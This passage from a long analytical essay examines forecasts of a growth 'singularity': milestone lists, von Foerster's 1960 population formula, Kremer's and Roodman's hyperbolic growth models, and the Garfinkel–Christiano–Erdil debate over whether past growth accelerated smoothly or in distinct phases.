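Schmidhuber suggests that such lists may reflect how societies remember. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate, but history books give equal space to the last century, the century before it, the two centuries before that, and so on. The events they include might then be 100, 200, 400 and 800 years old. The intervals between these events halve toward the present, so the formula puts the limit at the date the books are written, whatever that date is.

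Several published limits fall close to the year in which they were calculated. Panov's limit of 2004 came from work he first presented in 2003. Korotayev reports that the American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 from one calculation, though another gave 2025. The limit of Meyer's dates is an exception, falling almost 250 years after he published them.

Modis (2025) discusses this problem in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He argues that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for any to have been forgotten. This is a fair answer to the worry that old events are missing, but it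 doesn't address the possibility that some recent events on the list will later look minor. This matters because recent events have the most influence on the limit.

Korotayev has a better reply. He had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and many of the dates, but changed his mind because Modis and Panov had independently produced nearly the same curve. They shared no sources and chose quite different events, especially for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. This makes it unlikely that either author simply picked events to get the result. But if people generally remember the past in the way Schmidhuber describes, independent lists would agree for that reason too.

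The lists also mix very different things. Modis's includes the first stars, flowering plants, decimals and the transistor, and he has to assume that all of them are about equally important. Even the order of events can change from one list to another. In his 2002 list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago, while the 2025 list puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

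A list with only one kind of event avoids this problem. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) describes an analysis by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou of 14 economic crises in Western history, from 6500 BCE to 1975. They found a ratio of 1.32 and a limit of 2080, give or take 30 years. At that ratio, the time left before 2080 should have shrunk 37-fold over the 13 intervals, but it shrank 82-fold, so the pattern holds only if the list omits about three crises. Nottale's *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) counted the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as a success and predicted the next crises for 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. The pandemic recession of 2020 fits, but the financial crisis of 2008 falls outside the predicted periods.

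### Acceleration or a peak?

Modis doesn't expect the intervals to keep shrinking. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Since he treats all milestones as equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the interval after it. He therefore derives complexity from the intervals instead of measuring it separately, which makes it essentially the same as Korotayev's rate.

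In 2002, Modis compared two curves for this quantity. One grows by a constant ratio forever. The other is the slope of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so its slope peaks and then falls. He preferred the logistic, which had a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the other curve. On the logistic, the peak came around 1990, and the next milestone would come 38 years after the last, in about 2033.

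The constant-ratio curve gave a much more testable forecast, with milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, then at ever shorter intervals until they were days apart. Modis reported in his update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared. He later counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast but much too late for the constant-ratio one.

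Modis now uses 14 human milestones, from fire to AI, and expects the next in 2050–2052, followed by others at increasingly long intervals. The evidence for this slowdown is thin. In the version of the list in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the intervals since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The last two ratios of each interval to the next are 1.0 and 1.6, below the average of 2.2. But a ratio of 1.2 earlier in the list was followed by one of 3.2, so low ratios don't necessarily mean that the pace of change has peaked.

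LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* observes that Modis's earlier data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. The new list could also be either. If its average ratio continues, the next milestone comes in about 2036 and the limit in 2046. The two readings will give different results within about ten years, if people can agree on what counts as a milestone.

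### What the limiting date can mean

The limit, whether 2029 or 2194, is best understood as a date by which the pattern must break, if it has not broken already. Continuing the pattern until then would require infinitely many transitions, but each transition takes time, so the intervals can't shrink to days and then seconds.

Korotayev thinks it has. He interprets the limit as a sign of a turning point, after which change slows. He points out that world population growth left its accelerating curve in the early 1970s, decades before that curve's limit. In HSE University's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he puts the turning point in 2018 and expects another wave of acceleration from 2030, with a limit around 2106.

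Bellina and colleagues argue that the limit comes from using a continuous curve, and that a model which moves forward in steps never reaches infinity. This is true if the steps have a fixed length, but their forecast moves between milestones at intervals of 45, 30 and 20 years. Each interval is about two thirds of the one before, so the milestone dates also approach a limit, shortly after 2100 by their calendar.

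For a forecast of economic growth, the next transition matters more than the limit, and most of the milestones on these lists did not change the growth rate. Roodman notes that Hanson's growth phases would also converge if they continued. If the phases began in about 2 million BCE, 8000 BCE and 1750 CE, the intervals between them were roughly 1,990,000 and 9,750 years, so the second was about 200 times shorter than the first. If the next interval had shrunk by the same factor, the next transition would have come 48 years after the Industrial Revolution began, in about 1798. The later dates in this literature therefore depend on milestones that did not change economic growth.

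## Growth that accelerates continuously: from von Foerster to Roodman

Instead of using milestones or phases, a forecaster can fit a single curve to population or output. On this view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions were periods of faster growth within one long acceleration, in which growth sped up because the economy got larger. Such growth is hyperbolic, meaning the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The best known of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

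### Why the curve reaches infinity

If y is the size of the economy or of the population, the equation is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B).

The left side is the amount by which y grows in a year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s · y^B. The constant s sets the pace, and B determines how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. If B is 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%.

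When B is greater than 0, the solution is

y = (s · B · (t_c − t))^(−1/B),

where t_c is the date at which y becomes infinite. Putting this into the formula for the growth rate gives g = 1/(B · (t_c − t)), so the time left is

t_c − t = 1/(B · g).

Suppose B is 1 and the economy grows by 3% a year. Output would then become infinite in 33 years. The economy takes half that time, about 17 years, to double. By then it is growing by 6% a year, so the next doubling takes about 8 years and the one after that about 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, just as infinitely many shrinking intervals between milestones can have a finite sum.

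### Doomsday

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this equation to world population. They argued that people differ from other animals in how their numbers affect growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and cooperate, and a large enough coalition might behave like a single player in a game against nature. Each new member makes the coalition stronger, so growth speeds up as numbers rise.

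They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got the best fit with

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99,

where N is population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The exponent is 1/B, so B is almost exactly 1. The typical error was about 7%.

The fraction 0.87 puts the date on 13 November. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The date had a standard error of 5.5 years, so the fit could not identify the year, let alone the day.

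Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This suggests that population had long stayed close to the same curve, but not that it would keep following the curve until that date.

When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive, going by the figure in TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The table compares the 1960 formula with the population series that Roodman uses:

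| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For more than thirty years, world population exceeded the formula's predictions. In 1987, Umpleby published a follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the predicted level only around 1993, a date that IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) also gives.

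The growth rate had fallen below the forecast much earlier. The formula predicted population growth of 1.6% a year in 1965, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.4% in 1985. Actual growth was about 1.9% in both the 1960s and the 1970s, then 1.7% in the 1980s. Anyone tracking the growth rate could have seen the break in the late 1970s, fifteen years before it became apparent in total population.

The curve failed because people began to have smaller families. The Hungarian news site Origo explains in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) that population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. Once more children survived, parents had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures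 that Roodman cites.

Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling population that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below half that level, as IBTimes UK reports, though nobody built a worldwide control mechanism.

Yakovenko retested the curve with data up to 2023. If B is 1, plotting 1/N against time gives a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the curve reaches infinity, so any departure from the curve is easy to see. The line is nearly straight from 1700 to 2000 and, if extended, would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700 it is only about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 it bends away from zero. The 1960 paper found this pattern in two thousand years of data, but it holds well for only about three hundred years.

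Yakovenko forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of an infinite population. This already looks too low, since the population has reached about that number and is still growing. Origo cites a United Nations projection of a 10.3 billion peak in 2084.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper did not explain in any detail how cooperation speeds up growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same equation from the economic argument that more people produce more ideas, and better ideas let the same land support more people.

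In the simplest version of the model, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Population grows until income per person falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. If a third of output goes to the owners of land, α is two thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

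Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An invention costs the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so everybody can benefit from each new idea. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Since population follows technology, the growth rate of population is also proportional to its size, as in the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

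This argument applies to the world as a whole, not to single countries. Belgium is rich even though it has few inventors, because it can use inventions from elsewhere.

Kremer's figures roughly agree with the prediction. Between 1750 and 1960, population grew about 4.2-fold and its growth rate rose about 4.5-fold, which on its own implies a B of about 1.05. From 1 million BCE to 1960, population grew 24,000-fold and its growth rate rose 6,800-fold, which implies a B of about 0.87.

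Roodman reports that Kremer's regression on data up to 1960 estimates B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, and that another version estimates it at 1.03. B might also be lower for theoretical reasons. In the model, B is about two thirds if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. B therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

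The theory also predicts that dividing the world would slow its growth. If B is 1, cutting all contact between two equal halves leaves each with half as many inventors and half the growth rate. With exponential growth, the division would have no effect, because two halves that each grow by 1% a year together grow by 1%.

Rising seas created a natural experiment about 12,000 years ago, when they separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. Kremer found that technology and population later grew faster in places that started with larger populations. According to a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology in 1500, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Next came Australia, with hunters and gatherers, and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. Collins, in *More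 people, more ideas*, adds a fifth and still smaller population on Flinders Island, near Tasmania. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes how its people died out.

If population had no effect, five places would line up in this order only once in 120 times. But the larger regions also had more land, and probably more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would have helped them however many inventors they had. The comparison is decent evidence that population matters, but we can't use it to tell whether B is 0.5 or 1, and the forecast date depends heavily on that.

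### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman applies the hyperbolic equation to world output and adds two terms to it:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW.

Here Y is world output. The first term is the same as before. The second is a steady gain or loss at rate δ, which would be negative if, for example, people gradually forgot useful knowledge. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a tiny random step and σ is the shocks' typical size.

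The shocks matter because their effects build up. An epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years would leave the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly. Earlier methods mostly treated departures from the curve as errors with no effect on what came later, whereas Roodman's model predicts each observation from the one before it.

He chose the odd form of the last term for mathematical convenience. It makes X = Y^(−B) follow an equation that financial economists already use for interest rates, and whose probabilities have an exact formula. X shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. It corresponds to 1/N in Yakovenko's graph, except that random shocks push it up and down.

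If the model is right, Roodman's method estimates B more precisely than the one Kremer used. In simulated histories with a known B, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the earlier method.

Roodman fitted his model to four versions of the data. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE, and for the years since 1950 he used either every year or roughly one year in ten. He slightly prefers the version that begins in 10,000 BCE and has fewer modern observations, because it leaves out the time before people had language, when ideas must have spread very differently, and is less sensitive to short-run economic fluctuations. This version gives a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median explosion year of 2047 (standard error 8 years).

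| Start of data | Observations since 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Growth in 2019 that fits this year | Explosion year if growth in 2019 was 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7% | 2083 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2% | 2072 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3% | 2097 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5% | 2079 |

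(The last two columns come from the formula 1/(B · g), which ignores shocks and δ.)

Errors in the ancient data have very little effect on Roodman's median forecast. Roodman divided the figure for 10,000 BCE by about 2.7 and reduced later figures by less, because the data for later dates are better. This moved the median from 2047 to 2050, and raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. The choice between yearly and ten-yearly data since 1950 has a much larger effect, moving the median by 26 years.

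The model also implies only about a one in 10^69 chance that output never explodes. This figure assumes that the equation and its fitted parameters are correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is vastly larger.

### A date of 2047 needs growth the world doesn't have

The table shows that these dates are hard to reconcile with recent growth. With a B of 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, the formula puts the explosion about 60 years after 2019, in about 2079. For it to come in 2047, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year already in 2019. In Roodman's own series, it grew by 2.9% that year.

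The gap arises because the model starts from the actual level of output in 2019 but takes the growth rate from its fit to all of history. Its estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7% for an economy of that size. The forecast therefore assumes that growth will more than double at once, for no stated reason, and then keep accelerating. The other three versions have the same problem to different degrees, and correcting for it delays every predicted date by at least 23 years.

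World economic growth since 2019 has remained below the rate needed for output to reach infinity in 2047. That path would require growth of about 8.7% a year by now, but actual growth is still only 3% to 3.5%.

These figures are less of a problem for the later date. A hyperbola starting from 3% growth in 2019 would have reached only about 3.4% by 2026, which is hard to distinguish from no acceleration. But if growth stays at 3%, the formula will always put infinity about 60 years ahead, so the predicted date will get a year later every year.

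When Roodman used his preferred data series only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. Using DeLong's output estimates up to 2000 gave a median of 2022, which has passed.

Roodman's own tests show the same weakness. For each observation, the model gives a range of likely values based on the previous one. If the model is right, actual output should be equally likely to fall in any part of its range, and a high result at one date should not make a high result at the next more likely. The preferred version passes the first test, though perhaps only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the second, and the two versions with yearly data fail both.

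Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the model's predicted ranges, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. It has overestimated growth since 1960, with output lower in the predicted range each time. This pattern in the errors is even stronger when Roodman predicts each observation using only earlier data.

He also fitted the model to population alone. B hardly changed, at 0.56, but the median explosion year moved to 2175 (standard error 48 years), more than a century later than for output. Population was growing by only about 1.1% a year in 2019. At that rate the simple formula gives 2186, so the fitted curve nearly agrees with recent growth.

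The fits to output per person are much worse. Half of the simulated histories that start from the ancient figures explode by about 6800 BCE. Roodman expected the model to suit these series less well, because it treats each series as the only cause of its own growth, and income per person depends on other things.

### What an infinite forecast can mean

None of these authors expects output to become infinite. Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population and economic data in 2001 and argued that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the date marks a break in the pattern, as it does with the milestone lists. The break comes when something the equation leaves out becomes important.

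Population fits this reading fairly well, since its growth changed course within about 60 years of the predicted infinity. But a forecaster can't use the reading to predict what the new regime will be. In 1960 it would have been equally consistent with famine, settlements in space or smaller families.

Roodman names three things his model leaves out that could matter as growth speeds up:

- Real economies don't reinvest their output continuously and instantly. The equation may be a good approximation at 1% growth per year but not at 1% per hour. Output could still become enormous before this mattered.
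- People would respond to such rapid change, and might save, spend and invest quite differently. The model assumes that they carry on as before.
- Production uses up natural resources and depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and from inside the Earth.

Roodman simulated an economy in which output draws on natural resources that renew slowly. At first, the slow increase in resources brings the explosion in output forward by about a thousand years. But as output starts to explode, it uses up the resources, and production falls to zero. A model of accelerating growth can therefore end in collapse instead of infinite output.

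Another simulation shows how sensitive such an economy can be to its starting point. The economy has four inputs (technology, capital, population and education), each of which depends on output. It eventually explodes when all inputs but population start at 0.03117, but shrinks away when they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower.

Roodman concludes from results like these that the human economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests. He wrote in a summary for Open Philanthropy that the future might bring an explosion or an implosion, for example through environmental damage or AI, but that a mixture was more likely.

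This conclusion is more plausible than a date of 2047, but it also depends on the model's assumptions. If every input grows with output and output grows with every input, steady growth is almost impossible, whatever the historical data look like. Roodman points out that the standard model has the opposite bias. It produces steady growth because economists assume that some inputs, usually technology and population, grow at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. The historical record supports acceleration over ten thousand years and fairly steady growth over the last two hundred, and neither model explains both well.

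Another problem with the version that starts in 1 million BCE is that it gives a 98% chance that an economy starting from that level would never have taken off. We could be the lucky survivors, since nobody would be around to study the other outcomes. Roodman allows for this but says the model is surely incomplete. That seems the better explanation, since the model can't represent how population and income kept each other in check for most of history.

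### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's mechanism is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The demographic transition, the change from large to small families as countries get richer, breaks the loop because higher output no longer leads to more people.

Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per person gradually rises. If people with high incomes have fewer children, population growth eventually slows, even though the same mechanism had made it accelerate for thousands of years.

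Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the most plausible models, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires ever more researchers. If population grows at a steady rate, so does the economy. These models are therefore consistent with the fact that growth has not sped up since 1880, which is surprising under Roodman's model. But they also imply that growth would accelerate if higher output once again led to more people.

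The United States is an apparent exception to this explanation. Roodman notes that its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed about the same. A likely reason is that growth in the number of researchers did not slow along with population growth. American research grew much faster than the population, and the country could also use ideas from the rest of the world. A rising share of people in research can make up for slower population growth for a long time, but that share can't exceed 100%.

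The essay *Hyperbolic growth* accepts that growth had been slowing for about forty years but still bets that acceleration will resume. It argues that extending the slowdown indefinitely is at least as speculative as extending the longer trend. In its example, the economy completes a twenty-year doubling in 2025, then doubles again by 2035 and again by 2040. Doubling between 2025 and 2035 would require average growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. The essay also allows for the acceleration to start in 2045 or 2075, so slow growth in the next few years would be little evidence against its forecast.

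Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity because the world could no longer turn extra output into extra researchers quickly enough. The essay suggests that AI might restore this feedback loop. If machines could replace human researchers, a richer economy could build more machines, and the number of researchers would not depend on how many children people chose to have.

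Closing the feedback loop would make hyperbolic growth possible again, but its speed would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Roodman gives a formula that links B to the returns on research, under simplifying assumptions. His estimate of 0.55 for B implies that these returns have stayed roughly constant over the last twelve thousand years. American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest that they are now falling steeply, and putting the lower figure into the formula gives a B of about 0.15. Starting from 3% growth, output would then reach infinity in about 220 years instead of 60.

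## Whether the historical record shows sudden changes or steady acceleration

Erdil's use of waiting times assumes that growth changed in distinct transitions, while Roodman's curve assumes that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The two views differ most about the farming era. If farming was a distinct phase, growth stayed at roughly one rate for thousands of years. On Roodman's curve, with his estimate of 0.55 for B, growth becomes about 13 times faster whenever output grows a hundredfold, and output grew by slightly more than that between 5000 BCE and 1500.

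A thirteenfold change should be easy to see in good data, but most of the figures for the farming era are guesses, and some come from people who already had a growth curve in mind.

### How researchers build the series

Roodman calculates world output by multiplying population by income per person. His population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for 10,000 BCE onwards, and from three estimates by Edward Deevey (1960) for earlier dates. His figures for income per person in the years 1 and 1000, and from 1500 onwards, come from the economist Angus Maddison. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills the gaps by letting income rise along with population. Income reaches $566 by 1500, a rise that adds only half a doubling to output in 11,500 years.

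DeLong, whose series Hanson used, inferred early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. DeLong applied this relationship to population estimates going back to 1 million BCE, reasoning that when production limits population, higher income leads to more people. As Roodman points out, the relationship comes from a period when much of the world was escaping that limit, so it may not hold for earlier periods.

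The method's results also differ from estimates that Maddison published later, in which income per person grew faster after the year 1000 than before it. Maddison's figures fall slightly from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rise to $566 by 1500. DeLong's rise from $404 to $494 over the same thousand years and then barely change.

DeLong multiplies the growth in output between 1800 and 2000 by four to account for new and better goods. Roodman leaves out this adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he can't measure. The adjustment adds two doublings, which probably explains much of the disagreement over whether output has doubled about seven and a half times or ten times during the industrial era. Because it covers only the last two centuries, it also makes the Industrial Revolution look more abrupt.

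The forager estimates are weaker still. One of the two that Hanson preferred comes from genetic evidence about the number of people we descend from, which may be much smaller than the number then alive. The other seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its assumed density of 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres gives 9.65 million people, but the stated total is half a million. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures, though only because nobody has clearly improved on them.

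Deevey put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.3 million in 25,000 BCE. If it then reached 4 million by 10,000 BCE, the forager population doubled five times, compared with 8.9 times in Hanson's model. The doubling time also fell, from about 230,000 years to 160,000 and then 60,000. That looks more like steady acceleration than a phase with a constant doubling time, but four guesses are too little evidence to establish a trend.

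Researchers also disagree about whether the forager phase began 2 million or only about 200,000 years ago. If the starting population is the same for both dates, the later date gives the same number of doublings, each ten times as fast. But by Deevey's figures there were already about 1.5 million people in 200,000 BCE, so a phase that began then had only 1.4 doublings before farming.

### How good are the population figures?

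HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, gives rough error ranges for past populations, which Roodman reports as ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. The ranges come with no stated probability of containing the true figure. At ±75%, the highest figure in the range is seven times the lowest, and at ±100% the lowest is zero. Published estimates of world population agree much more closely, rarely differing by more than 30%, but mainly because researchers copied or adjusted one another's figures.

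Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones estimated past populations. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The two said they hadn't just pulled their figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but they gave populations back to 400 BCE. They had no useful data for Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they assumed its population was half of Iran's.

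When McEvedy and Jones had no other evidence, they often estimated a region's population by judging how many people its economy could support. Using those estimates to measure the economy is therefore circular. Maddison's figures offer only a limited check, because he took most of his early populations from their atlas and changed only 23% of them for the year 1000.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries. Errors for individual countries could partly cancel out in a world total, but they cancel well only if they are independent, and McEvedy and Jones often gave the same growth to countries they thought were similar.

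McEvedy and Jones put the world population in 1 CE 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, partly because this suited the "exponentially rising curve" they expected. The evidence for acceleration during the farming era depends heavily on that choice. Their atlas has about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled every 1,850 years before 1 CE and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up by about 60%. If the true figure for 1 CE was 50% higher, which is well within HYDE's range, population doubled every 1,670 years before 1 CE and every 2,040 years afterwards, so growth slowed down.

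These errors hardly affected the explosion date in Roodman's model, but they make it very difficult to tell what shape growth had before 1500.

### Garfinkel's test

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published the results of a hobby project that, as he put it, had got out of hand. The question in his title, *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, turns on whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, as Kremer's theory requires. Garfinkel fitted the equation

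growth rate = a · P^b

to population P from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. The exponent b corresponds to Roodman's B, so growth accelerates if b is above 0.

With data up to 1700, b lies roughly between −0.2 and 0.5, and it isn't clearly positive until about 1750. Giving more weight to observations that cover longer periods makes b positive for most of the record. But this result comes mostly from one observation, which covers 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, b is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

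Adding later data doesn't help distinguish a sudden change from steady acceleration. Garfinkel imagines an economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Its growth rate jumps once, with no long acceleration, but the regression still gives a clearly positive b. We would therefore expect Kremer's positive estimate from the full data in either case.

Garfinkel mainly finds that we know little about early growth, which is a weaker claim than that growth didn't accelerate. His range for b excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model, but its upper end is close to the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population. Roodman objected in the discussion that the focus on 1 missed the important question, because any b above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

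Garfinkel also looked at newer population estimates, which archaeologists make by counting radiocarbon-dated remains such as bones and charcoal. In many regions these show a burst of growth, which archaeologists often link to intensive farming, followed by little growth or a decline. This pattern looks more like sudden change than steady acceleration. However, he read the results off published graphs without analysing them statistically, and he thought there was a one in three chance that such data are useless for this question.

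Garfinkel leaned towards sudden change mainly for other reasons. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, seems to have made very little technological progress at the time. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold growth down whatever the population size. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, until coal removed that limit. He concluded that a one-off change was at least about as plausible as a long acceleration.

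### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had written the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, replied to *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*. He accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but thought that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for acceleration without adding any for sudden change. A model with three phases has more adjustable numbers and fits the data after 1500 badly, and he thought people took it seriously mainly because of a folk belief in two great revolutions. He argued that if we distrust guesses about ancient populations, we should distrust that belief too.

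Christiano was also unimpressed by the radiocarbon data. Growth seems to change at a different time in each region, and he had found that histories randomly generated from a smooth model often look like two curves joined together.

Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, finance and organised research. Christiano replied that so many differences make a sudden change less likely, because all seven would have had to appear together. If they had appeared one after another, growth would have risen gradually.

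Garfinkel answered that they changed within the same few centuries and probably helped to cause one another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. This makes a single transition plausible, though not a very sudden one, since the chain of causes took several centuries.

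They also disagreed about how much to attribute to chance. Christiano thought that a forecast made in the year 1000 with Roodman's model could have dated the Industrial Revolution only to within 500 to 1,000 years, though he hadn't checked the figure. On that scale, China falling a few centuries behind Europe needs no special explanation, although historians have written books to explain it.

The economic historian Anton Howes argued that output figures might hide sudden changes. The first users of an invention gain a lot and later users gain less, so what looks like smooth growth is really many bursts close together, each of which tapers off. Even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

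After this debate, Cold Takes still considered the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

### Christiano and Erdil on British growth

Christiano returned to the argument in March 2022, in the comments on Erdil's essay. Erdil called the hyperbolic model obviously wrong and asked how it could explain two centuries of nearly constant growth in income per person in Britain and the United States. Christiano replied that British income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, which is growth of about 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. He conceded that a hyperbolic model would have predicted a fourfold rise in the growth rate instead of a twofold one, and that the slowdown since 1960 is a bigger problem for the model.

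Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters, and Christiano thought it unsurprising that a model with that many could avoid the long runs of errors in Roodman's model. Erdil sketched a phase model with five parameters but did not fit it to any data.

A fairer comparison would judge the models by their predictions instead of their fit. Christiano suggested fitting both models to the history available at the end of each century, then scoring the probabilities they gave for growth in the next century. He guessed that Roodman's model would win.

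Erdil thought this might be true but preferred to score models on a different question, which was how likely output is to grow more than eightfold in the next period as long as its last doubling time. This is close to asking whether a transition is about to happen. He expected a phase model to do better on this question if the models had equal numbers of parameters. Christiano objected that such growth almost never happens. He counted at most one case in all of history, while Erdil counted two.

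Neither of them ran these tests during the exchange. Even if they had, a model that predicts ordinary centuries well could still be poor at predicting a transition, and one or two transitions are too few to show whether it is.

Erdil softened his position when Christiano cited estimates of Britain's total output, which show average growth of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% from 1781 until the early twentieth century. At 0.6%, an economy doubles in about 115 years, roughly ten times as fast as a typical farming society. Growth also changed within these periods, reaching about 1% around 1781 and more than 3% later in the twentieth century. Christiano asked whether, on the phase view, Britain had already gone through its transition by 1476.

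Erdil said it definitely had not. He thought the transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the close of the Napoleonic Wars. His evidence included a sharp break in British income per person in the middle of the seventeenth century, but he now noticed that the break coincided with the Civil War and did not appear in total output. He agreed that the British figures favour a smoother model over one with phases, and that the evidence was less clear than he had thought. He also admitted that Hanson's model describes the details of transitions poorly.

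He still wouldn't trust a hyperbolic model, especially one adjusted to match recent history, to predict whether growth will jump in the next 50 or 100 years. He also expected AI to bring another growth phase that would eventually end. His caution is reasonable, but his concession also weakens his own forecast, because counting past transitions is only useful if they were distinct enough to count.

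### When did English productivity start to grow?

Total output can grow simply because there are more people, so a change in productivity is better evidence of a new way of growing. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from given quantities of land, labour and capital.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities for such a long period. With a fixed amount of land, wages fall as population rises. In its simplest form, their equation is

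log wage = constant + log productivity − α · log population.

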